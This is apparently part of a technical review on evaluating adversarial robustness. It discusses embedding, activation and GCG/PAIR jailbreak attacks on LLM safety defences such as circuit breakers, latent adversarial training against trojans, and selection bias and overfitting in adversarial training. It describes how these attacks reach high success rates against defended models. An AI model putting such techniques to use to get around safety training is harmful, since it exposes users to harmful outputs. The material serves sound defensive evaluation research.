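The first two changes added no computation and raised the success rate by more than 40 points. The attack had no radius to limit it, so it should always have succeeded, and the original 9.6% was a warning sign. The final 100% is enough to refute the claim of robustness, but it can't be used to rank the defence against others, because three models without the defence also reached 100%.

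### A grid of six settings and two judges

Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, ran a proper grid on Llama-3-8B. Their six settings differed in learning rate, starting text and stopping threshold, and they tried all six on each of 41 harmful behaviours. They compared circuit breakers with RepBend, a related defence, and with their own "triplet" training, which pushes the model's internal representations of harmful and harmless text apart. Two judges scored the same responses:

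| Model | Single settings, HarmBench judge | Worst per behaviour, HarmBench judge | Worst per behaviour, StrongREJECT judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 54–98% | 100% | 90.2% |
| Circuit breakers | 27–54% | 90.2% | 29.3% |
| RepBend | 2–37% | 73.2% | 39.0% |
| Triplet | 17–32% | 65.9% | 12.2% |
| Triplet with adversarial training | 10–41% | 75.6% | 4.9% |

For circuit breakers, pooling the settings raised the success rate from 54% to 90%, whereas pooling AutoAttack's four attacks on deterministic image classifiers gained at most 2.2 points. Against circuit breakers, the six settings behaved almost like independent tries. Their average success rate was 38.7%, and six independent attacks that each succeeded at that rate would together break about 95% of the behaviours. More settings might therefore have raised some of the pooled figures further, as Simko and colleagues acknowledge.

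The choice of judge mattered even more. RepBend beats circuit breakers under the HarmBench judge but loses to them under StrongREJECT. Simko and colleagues think the HarmBench judge relies too heavily on the opening of a response, and so counts some responses as successful attacks when they begin by agreeing and then turn into nonsense. That would inflate the attack success rate most against defences designed to produce nonsense.

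Pooling also accumulates the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flagged 5% of harmless responses, independently, it would flag at least one of 20 harmless responses 64% of the time. Schwinn and Geisler checked 20 responses that their judge had marked as harmful and found one mistake, on a request where other responses really were harmful. Their conclusion therefore seems to hold, but any evaluation that takes the worst of many responses needs a check like this.

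### Choosing a layer, and latent adversarial training

PGD can also perturb a model's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. If f is the part of the model before the chosen layer and g is the part after it, the attack searches for a δ that raises the loss of g(f(x) + δ). The layer becomes another axis of the grid, but each layer has its own allowed region for δ, so changing the layer changes the threat model as well as the search. The highest loss over several layers is appropriate when the attacker may choose among them.

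Much of the work on such perturbations uses them for training. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, extended this approach from image classifiers to language models of up to 7 billion parameters. They wanted to fix failures that developers haven't found, such as trojans (hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off), rather than stop an attacker who can edit activations. Finding the trigger by searching through inputs may be very hard, but a perturbed activation might set off the same behaviour without it.

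Casper and colleagues trained models with untargeted attacks and tested them on trojans and on kinds of input attack not used in training. On ImageNet, latent training gave better trade-offs between ordinary and robust accuracy than training on perturbed images. With Llama-2-7B-chat, latent training removed trojans better than embedding-level training on one dataset and worse on another, and some configurations of either method made a trojan harder to remove. They warn that the size of a latent perturbation is hard to interpret and that the method is sensitive to the choice of layer. They settled on layer 3 of 24 in one language model and layer 4 of 32 in another.

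Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, switched to targeted attacks. They perturbed four evenly spaced layers, each with its own radius, because this usually worked better than perturbing one. They then tested the models with attacks in real text, including GCG, which uses gradients to shortlist token substitutions and then tries them out. GCG succeeded against Llama-3-8B 19.7% of the time before any extra training, 3.9% after ordinary training to refuse harmful requests, and 0.9% after refusal training combined with embedding and latent adversarial training. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

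A model can also achieve a low attack success rate by refusing nearly everything. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) ran latent adversarial training on 66 short statements about personality instead of thousands of harmful requests. They also measured how often Qwen3-8B refused harmless prompts that look suspicious. The original model refused 53% of them, their version refused 66%, and a version trained on harmful requests refused 99%. The two trained versions had similar attack success rates, so they would have looked about equally good without this test.

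Recent papers use different settings. Merzouk and colleagues trained with a radius of 6 and 16 steps at the embeddings and four layers, whereas *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses a radius of 2 and 8 steps at four layers. A stated radius may also be larger than the attack can reach. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives a radius of 6, 16 steps and a learning rate of 0.001. With sign steps of that size and 4,096 activations per token, 16 steps could move one token's activations by at most 1.02. The attack could therefore never reach a limit of 6 per token, though it could if the limit applied to a whole 100-token prompt. With plain gradient steps, the distance would depend on the size of the gradient. Evaluators should therefore report the length of the final perturbations.

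An evaluator who attacks a defence only at the layer where it was trained will probably overestimate its robustness. *Where to Defend?* (2026) tested this on a small transformer that encodes sentences for transmission over a noisy channel. It trained defences at three points in the network and attacked each one at all three. The defence trained at the attacked point was the most reliable, though one trained earlier in the network occasionally did better. A chat model may behave differently, but it is easy to test other layers too.

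### Testing every step, and counting the compute

According to *AdversariaLLM*, most toolboxes evaluate only the last prompt of an attack or the one with the best loss, and often use only the model's single most probable response. Its own toolbox tests the model at every step by default and can sample many responses. As with images, testing every step catches attacks that succeed midway and later fail, and shows whether success is still rising at the end. Users normally receive sampled responses, so a prompt that produces a harmful response only occasionally still matters. The most probable response to such a prompt will usually look safe, but repeated sampling can reveal the harmful one. Results should therefore state the number of samples, as they should for randomised image defences.

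Some methods use nearly all the computation for these checks to find one good prompt, while others use it to sample many responses to simple prompts. *AdversariaLLM* records model queries, elapsed time and arithmetic operations, and keeps the prompt search separate from the sampling.

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, turn such records into a curve of risk against compute. The horizontal axis is the average number of operations per request, and the vertical axis is the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded. One summary measure is the compute at which this share first reaches 50%. For a model with N parameters and a text of L tokens, they estimate that a forward pass takes 2NL operations and a backward pass takes twice that.

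Ehghaghi and colleagues tested only attacks in text, but the same arithmetic applies to PGD. For a model with 7 billion parameters and a 100-token text, a forward pass takes 1.4 trillion operations and a full PGD step takes 4.2 trillion. Generating a 250-token response takes another 3.5 trillion, so testing every step nearly doubles the computation, not counting the judge's own.

The curves can show differences between models with similar success rates. An attack called PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt, succeeded on 99% of requests against the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 97% against the largest. Reaching 50% took 15.5 trillion operations on the smallest and 38.9 trillion on the largest. For GCG, the largest model took twenty times as many operations as the smallest. But the largest model has 14 times as many parameters, so each forward pass takes about 14 times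 as much compute, and much of the GCG gap comes from larger steps rather than more of them. Some of the reported totals are also smaller than a single step should take under the paper's formula, so the comparisons are safer to use than the absolute figures.

### From perturbed embeddings to real text

Almost no point in embedding space corresponds to a text. If the nearest other token's embedding is farther away than ε, the original prompt is the only text in the allowed region. Casper and colleagues note that some activations deeper in the model also can't arise from any input. Even a sequence of valid tokens may be unreachable, because the tokenizer may never produce it. *AdversariaLLM* checked 750,000 candidate prompts from GCG and rejected 2% more than earlier filters had, with at least one extra rejection in 94% of the runs.

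A successful embedding attack therefore shows that the model can produce the output from some internal state, but not that any prompt produces that state. A failed attack within a small radius is little evidence that text attacks would fail, because an attacker can write a completely different prompt whose embeddings lie far outside that radius. If no perturbation of any size worked, no text with the same number of tokens could work either, but a failed PGD search can't establish that no such perturbation exists. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe a similar asymmetry for searches over paraphrases, where one success is conclusive but a failure counts only if the search covered the possibilities densely enough.

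The two kinds of attack can give very different results. Against circuit breakers, Simko and colleagues' embedding attacks succeeded on 90.2% of behaviours according to the HarmBench judge, while GCG succeeded on 2.9%. The true gap may be smaller, because GCG ran once with default settings. Schwinn and Geisler also mention that other testers had already got past circuit breakers with handwritten prompts.

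Some evidence suggests that robustness to embedding attacks and robustness to text attacks are correlated across versions of one model. Xhonneux and colleagues trained several versions of Gemma and found a correlation of 0.99 between the loss under embedding attacks and the loss under GCG. They suggest evaluating with embedding attacks instead, which need less compute. However, they seem to have compared only four models, because a correlation that high gives their reported p-value, 0.0075, at that sample size. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a theoretical reason why training on perturbed embeddings should help against text attacks, but its analysis uses a much simplified model of attention.

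How much an embedding attack result matters in practice also depends on who has the model's weights. Anyone who downloads an open model can edit its embeddings directly, so the attack is a real threat there. Users of a hosted model can send only text. For hosted models, Schwinn and Geisler regard embedding attacks as unrealistically strong, but still useful as a sanity check on claims of high robustness.

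## Choosing a defence on the measure that tests it

The designers of a defence usually train several versions, varying settings such as the training radius, the weight of a penalty term and the number of epochs (passes through the training data). They score each version under an attack and keep the one with the highest robust accuracy. If they publish that score, it may be too high because the version happened to do well on those particular images, or because the attack is unusually bad at finding that version's errors. Testing the version on new images corrects the first problem but not the second.

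### Luck with the images

Suppose that 20 configurations of a defence all have a true robust accuracy of 50%, that the attack finds every error, and that the designers score each configuration on 1,000 images. The standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5/1,000), or 1.58 percentage points, so some configurations will score about 48% and others about 52% by chance. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the best-scoring configuration will score about 53% on average, 3 points above its true robust accuracy.

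In practice the errors are not independent, because the designers usually score every configuration on the same images. If those images happen to be easy, all the scores rise together, which doesn't affect who wins or, on average, how far the winning score is from the truth. Let n be the number of configurations, N the number of images, p the true accuracy and ρ the correlation between the errors of any two configurations. The expected overstatement is about

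$$c_n\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}\,\sqrt{1-\rho},$$

where $c_n$ is the average highest value among n standard normal draws. With ρ = 0.75, the last factor is one half and the overstatement falls to about 1.5 points. Trying more configurations raises it slowly, since $c_n$ is 1.87 for 20 configurations and 2.51 for 100. Using all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images instead of 1,000 cuts it to 0.9 points with independent errors, or 0.5 with the correlation.

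The example is pessimistic in one respect, because configurations usually differ in robustness. If their true accuracies had a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest-scoring of 20 would on average be about 5 points more robust than a typical one, and its score would be only 1.4 points too high, even with independent errors. So choosing the highest-scoring configuration is worthwhile, but the paper shouldn't report the score used to choose it.

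Scoring the chosen defence again on images that were not used to choose it corrects the selection bias. On average, the new score equals the defence's true accuracy under that attack. Tuning an attack on the test images needs no such correction, because every error the attack finds is a real misclassification.

### Weakness in the attack

Now suppose that there are enough images for luck not to matter, but that the attack misses some errors:

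| Defence | True robust accuracy | Accuracy under the attack | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 47% | 2 points |
| B | 30% | 55% | 25 points |

The designers choose B because it scores 8 points higher, although A is 15 points more robust. On fresh images, A scores about 47% and B about 55%, because the attack fails on B in the same way as before. Testing on a million images would only make the designers more confident in the wrong choice. They need a different or stronger attack. If such an attack lowers A's score to 46% and B's to 33%, the order reverses. Running the same attack for more steps may not be enough if B's gradients point it in the wrong direction.

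Picking the defence with the highest measured accuracy favours robust defences, but also defences that happen to defeat the attack through obscurity. The more configurations the designers try, the more likely they are to find one of the second kind. If one configuration in 20 had its accuracy overstated by as much as B's, a single try would produce one 5% of the time, but 20 tries would produce at least one 64% of the time, and the designers would probably choose it.

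Uesato and colleagues warned that models may end up optimised for the surrogate risk, the loss that a particular attack finds, instead of the true adversarial risk. Choosing a defence by its results against that attack can have this effect, even if nobody intends it and no attack was used in training. The pressure is greater if the same attack also generated the training images, because training has then adjusted every weight in the network to resist it. Carlini and colleagues call training and testing on the same attack dangerous, and they expect the result to overstate robustness. They add that this holds even for the strongest known attack, which is probably no longer the strongest against a defence tuned to resist it.

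### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step adversarial training can produce a defence like B partway through a single run. Training on PGD takes roughly ten times as much computation as ordinary training, so many researchers instead train on FGSM, the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues. At some point in training, the network may lose nearly all its robustness to PGD while its accuracy under FGSM rises, which is called catastrophic overfitting. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* that the network has overfitted to a type of attack, which is unrelated to the split between training and test images.

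The collapse can be fast. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM at a radius of 8/255. Its accuracy on validation images under 10-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. When Pan repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11% between two consecutive saves, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 before the collapse to 0.00 after it, so the training attack was now pushing images in a direction unrelated to the harmful one.

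Choosing a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) by its accuracy under FGSM would therefore favour a collapsed network, whether accuracy is measured on training or validation images. A slightly longer attack can lead to the same mistake. In Pan's experiment, accuracy under 3-step PGD with steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while 10-step PGD broke the network. Pan attributes this to gradient masking. The short attack is also limited by its step size, because three such steps move a pixel by at most 6/255, which is less than the radius.

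The training loss gives almost no warning either. Pan kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout, and measured accuracy under PGD and training loss along the straight line from that average to the current weights. For the pairs saved after the collapse, the network lost 69–77% of its accuracy under PGD along this line, but the training loss never varied by more than 7.5%. Minimising a loss that changes so little does little to move the weights back towards the robust average.

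The training step size is one of the settings that cause the collapse. Huang, Fan and colleagues trained networks at a radius of 8/255 using FGSM from a random start. A step size of 10/255 caused no collapse in 30 epochs, but 14/255 did. Their explanation is that large steps put nearly all the training perturbations near the boundary of the allowed region, so the network can lower the loss there while the loss inside the region rises. On the images with the largest gradients, the loss ended up highest in the middle of the region. But larger steps also make the training attack stronger and the network more robust, until they cause the collapse. The best step size is therefore close to one that causes the collapse, and a designer who evaluates with FGSM while tuning can't tell them apart.

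*SORA* (2026) lists several kinds of remedy, including random starts, changes to the step size, and penalties during training. A network trained with any of them still needs to be checked with a longer attack. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) used random starts with the recommended step size of 10/255, but the network still collapsed when trained to convergence, and they had to reduce the step size to 7/255.

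### Robust overfitting and the choice of checkpoint

That paper is mainly about a different problem, robust overfitting, in which the network keeps getting better on perturbed training images but gets worse on perturbed test images under the same attack. Testing on new images reveals this without a stronger attack, whereas catastrophic overfitting shows up under a stronger attack even on the training images.

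Rice and colleagues report robust error, the percentage of images that the network misclassifies under attack, so lower is better. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on 10-step PGD for 200 epochs and divided the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after the first cut, robust error on the test set reached its lowest value, 43.2%. By the end of training it was 51.4%. The same thing happened on every dataset they tried:

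| Data and ℓ∞ radius | Lowest robust error | Robust error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographed house numbers), 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The ImageNet figures come from training a released network for longer, and they vary a lot from epoch to epoch. Smoother learning-rate schedules did not prevent the problem. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) still finds it on CIFAR-10, though it is much milder at a training radius of 2/255 than at larger ones.

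When checkpoints differ by 8 points, a comparison of two training methods can depend mostly on when each one stopped. Rice and colleagues found an example in TRADES, a variant of adversarial training with a reported robust error of 43.4%. Researchers generally regarded this as a substantial improvement on plain PGD training. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to completion, the best checkpoint on the test set had a robust error of 44.1%, and the final network had 50.6%. The published result therefore relied heavily on an early checkpoint chosen by its test performance. The released code stops at epoch 76, one epoch after the first cut in the learning rate. In their rerun of the original 100-epoch schedule, the checkpoint just after that cut did best on the test set.

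They then evaluated plain PGD training in the same way, with the same architecture, the same 20-step PGD attack and a checkpoint chosen on the test set. Its robust error was 42.3%, slightly lower than the published TRADES result. Most of the apparent progress had come from comparing an early checkpoint of TRADES with a late checkpoint of PGD training.

Choosing on the test set also leaks information about the test images into the choice. To measure the effect, Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images for validation and trained a smaller network on the rest. The checkpoint that did best on the validation images had a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set. The leak therefore lowered the measured error by about 0.2 percentage points, much less than the several points gained by stopping training at the right time.

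Going by the formula for luck, the leak was probably so small because the test set has 10,000 images and neighbouring checkpoints of one network make mostly the same mistakes, which leaves little independent noise to select on. Twenty networks trained separately would share fewer mistakes, so there would be more noise to select on. The 0.2 points also come from a single run, and they don't include any effect of the attack's weakness, because both choices used PGD.

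Later results suggest that choosing checkpoints with PGD also improves robustness to stronger attacks. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, trained a CIFAR-10 network with TRADES for 400 epochs and chose epoch 86 by its accuracy under 40-step PGD on validation images. On the test set, that checkpoint had 54.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 44.9% for the last one. The difference was slightly larger than under PGD, so the benefit of early stopping was not limited to the attack used for selection. With 20 million generated images added to the training data, robust overfitting practically disappeared, and the chosen and last checkpoints differed by at most 0.3 points.

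### What later evaluations do

Many researchers now choose a network using one set of data and one attack, then report its robustness using different data and different attacks. Wang and colleagues keep the first 1,024 training images for validation, score every epoch with 40-step PGD, and report AutoAttack on the test set. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) also stops training by PGD accuracy on validation data, then tests the final networks with Auto-PGD and AutoAttack. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) does this for more than twenty training methods, most of them one-step. It keeps the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under 10-step PGD on 1,000 validation images, then runs several stronger attacks on the test set, with three training runs per method.

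Their CIFAR-10 results show why the final attack has to differ from the selection attack. ELLE, a one-step method that encourages the loss to be locally linear, averaged 50.7% accuracy under 10-step PGD, 47.2% under 50-step PGD and 32.5% under AutoAttack, where the standard deviation was 25.3 points. For three runs, that mean and standard deviation imply that one network scored between 3% and 6% under AutoAttack, although none of the three can have scored much below 46% under 10-step PGD. The evaluators had used the selection attack to pick a checkpoint with almost no robustness, and only increasing the number of PGD steps to 50 would not have revealed most of the problem.

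More often, changing the attack changes the ranking slightly. LIET had the highest accuracy under 10-step PGD, at 56.7%, compared with 55.1% for PGD training with averaged weights. Under AutoAttack, PGD training led LIET by 50.5% to 50.0%.

The final attack can reveal that a bad checkpoint was selected, but it can't correct the selection. In the ELLE run that failed, an earlier or later checkpoint may have been much more robust, but it was not tested with a strong attack. Selecting checkpoints with a stronger attack would reduce this problem but would require more computation during training.

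Pan and Yao also give every method the same architecture, number of epochs, learning-rate schedule and label smoothing, which moves some of the correct label's weight to the other classes. They argue that a technique applied to all methods gives none of them an advantage. Sharing settings is easier than tuning every method equally, but it is fair only if the settings suit every method equally well. They set label smoothing to 0.4, whereas Wang and colleagues found that 0.1 worked best on their own network and that 0.4 lowered its accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.5 points. The gap between first and third place in Pan and Yao's AutoAttack results is also 0.5 points.

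### Choosing among six versions of GPT-2

In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) used the training attack to choose a defence. Elimadi wanted to test whether adversarial training makes a model easier to reverse-engineer, and needed a robust version of GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, to compare with an ordinary one. Elimadi trained six candidates and a standard control on the same billion tokens of web text. The candidates differed in the radius of the training attack, as a share of the average embedding length, and in the weight the training loss gave to perturbed text.

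The attack was PGD on the token embeddings, with ten steps of a quarter of the radius each, which together cover 2.5 radii, enough to cross the allowed region. Elimadi then tested each candidate on held-out text with the same attack and parameters. To qualify, a candidate's loss under the ten-step attack had to be within 0.10 nats (the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms) of its loss under a one-step attack. The candidate also had to keep its ability to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something, and all six did. Elimadi chose the qualifying candidate whose loss rose least under the ten-step attack.

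| Training radius | Weight on perturbed text | Gap between one and ten steps | Loss increase under ten steps | Passed the gap check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2 | 0.153 | 0.655 | No |
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.087 | 0.494 | Yes |
| 7.5% | 0.2 | 0.104 | 0.556 | No |
| 7.5% | 0.5 | 0.057 | 0.413 | Yes |
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.079 | 0.495 | Yes |
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.041 | 0.362 | Yes |
| Standard control | – | 0.907 | 1.642 | Not required |

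The held-out text protects against robust overfitting, because a model that resisted attacks only on its training sentences would have done badly on it. The result is also unlikely to be luck, because there were only six candidates, Elimadi set aside 100 million tokens for the robustness tests, and the loss increase falls steadily as either the radius or the weight goes up. The figure of 0.362 comes from the same text used to choose the winner, so it is biased in principle, but the bias should be tiny.

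The gap check protects against catastrophic overfitting, which Elimadi had good reason to worry about. An earlier model, trained with a one-step attack, had a loss of 1.20 under that attack and 24.70 under ten-step PGD, so it would have failed the check. But the six candidates had trained on the ten-step attack, which makes this failure much less likely. The check also didn't affect the choice, because the two candidates that failed it had the largest loss increases and would not have been chosen anyway.

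Neither safeguard covers a weakness that the one-step and ten-step attacks share. Both follow the model's gradient, so if the gradient is misleading, both may achieve very little. Suppose two models had these losses:

| Model | No attack | One step | Ten steps | True worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3.00 | 3.05 | 3.10 | 6.00 |
| Y | 3.00 | 3.30 | 3.36 | 3.40 |

Both pass the check, with gaps of 0.05 and 0.06. X then wins because its loss rises by only 0.10 under ten steps, compared with 0.36 for Y, even though X's worst case is far worse than Y's. Testing on held-out text would give the same result. A small gap is good evidence that the model has not overfitted to the one-step attack, but severe gradient masking would also produce a small gap.

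Image classifiers trained on multi-step PGD have mostly lost only a few points of accuracy under stronger attacks, so the fall from 1.642 to 0.362 in Elimadi's case is probably mostly real. The order of the best two candidates, which are 0.05 nats apart, is less certain. Testing the candidates and the control with several hundred PGD steps, restarts, other step sizes and a gradient-free attack would settle much of the doubt and take very little computation compared with training.

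The study's main conclusion depends less on the choice of defence than the loss figure does. All four qualifying defences needed fewer of the model's internal connections than the control to reproduce at least 90% of the behaviour under study, so choosing any of them would have led to the same conclusion. Readers can see this only because Elimadi reports results for all six candidates, not just the winner.

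### A protocol for selection

The following procedure guards against both errors:

1. Before training, write down the threat model, the configurations to try for the new defence and for each baseline, the rule for choosing among them, and the grid of attack settings for the final test.
2. Split the data into training examples, which set the weights, validation examples, which decide between checkpoints and configurations, and test examples, which nobody uses until the end.
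3. Score the checkpoints on the validation examples with a selection attack that is longer than the training attack.
4. Take the best few configurations of every method and attack them again on the validation examples with stronger attacks of different kinds. Choose on the per-example worst case.
5. Freeze the chosen networks and run the final grid on the test examples. Include at least one strong attack that played no part in training or selection.
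6. If there are signs that the final attack is failing, such as a loss still rising at the last step, add settings to the grid, run them on every defence, and keep all the earlier results.
7. Publish every configuration, with its validation score.

The third step can take little compute. With 49,000 training images and ten-step PGD, one epoch takes about 539,000 gradients, ten per image for the attack and one for the weights. Running ten-step PGD on 1,000 validation images adds 10,000 gradients, or about 2%, and 40-step PGD would add about 7%. These percentages are about five times as large for one-step training, but that is also when a longer attack is most necessary.

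A thousand validation images are enough to avoid an 8-point mistake about when to stop, but too few to separate close configurations. With a correlation of 0.75, the difference between two scores near 50% has a standard error of 1.1 points, so a one-point lead could easily be chance. The fourth step therefore carries several configurations forward, which also keeps a defence like A under consideration. If only B had gone through to the final test, the designers would have reported 33% and never learned that A could reach 46%.

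Before relying on a selection attack, designers can try it on a network they know to be weak. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing new attacks on deliberately broken models, and one that is easy to make is a network that has undergone catastrophic overfitting. Three-step PGD would fail this test, since it left such a network with 86% accuracy.

The sixth step lets the evaluator change the attack after seeing the test results, which is safe because added settings can only tighten the bound. The designers can't safely change the defence in the same way. If they change a training setting because of a test result, they have used the test examples as validation examples and the final attack as a selection attack. They then need new test examples and an attack that did not influence the change.

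Baselines need the same number of configurations, the same checkpoint rule and the same attacks as the new method. Fresh test examples do not correct for unequal tuning. In the earlier example where true accuracies varied by 3 points, the best of 20 configurations was about 5 points more robust than a typical one. That gain is real and would persist on fresh examples. If the baseline had only one configuration, the benefits of tuning would be mistaken for benefits of the new method, much as the benefits of early stopping were mistaken for benefits of TRADES.

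Designers should disclose the configurations that failed and those they abandoned halfway, so that readers can use the number of attempts to estimate how much of the selection score may be luck. Readers also need the result of every training run, because the best run doesn't show how often a method fails. On CIFAR-10, the training method that Pan started from collapsed in half its runs until Pan added a rule that resets the weights to their running average when validation robustness drops. Publishing only the successful runs would have made the method look reliable without that rule.

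Carlini and colleagues also ask designers to release the network they evaluated, because a retrained copy may behave differently. They mention that the researchers who re-examined the ICLR 2018 defences spent five times as long re-implementing them as attacking them.
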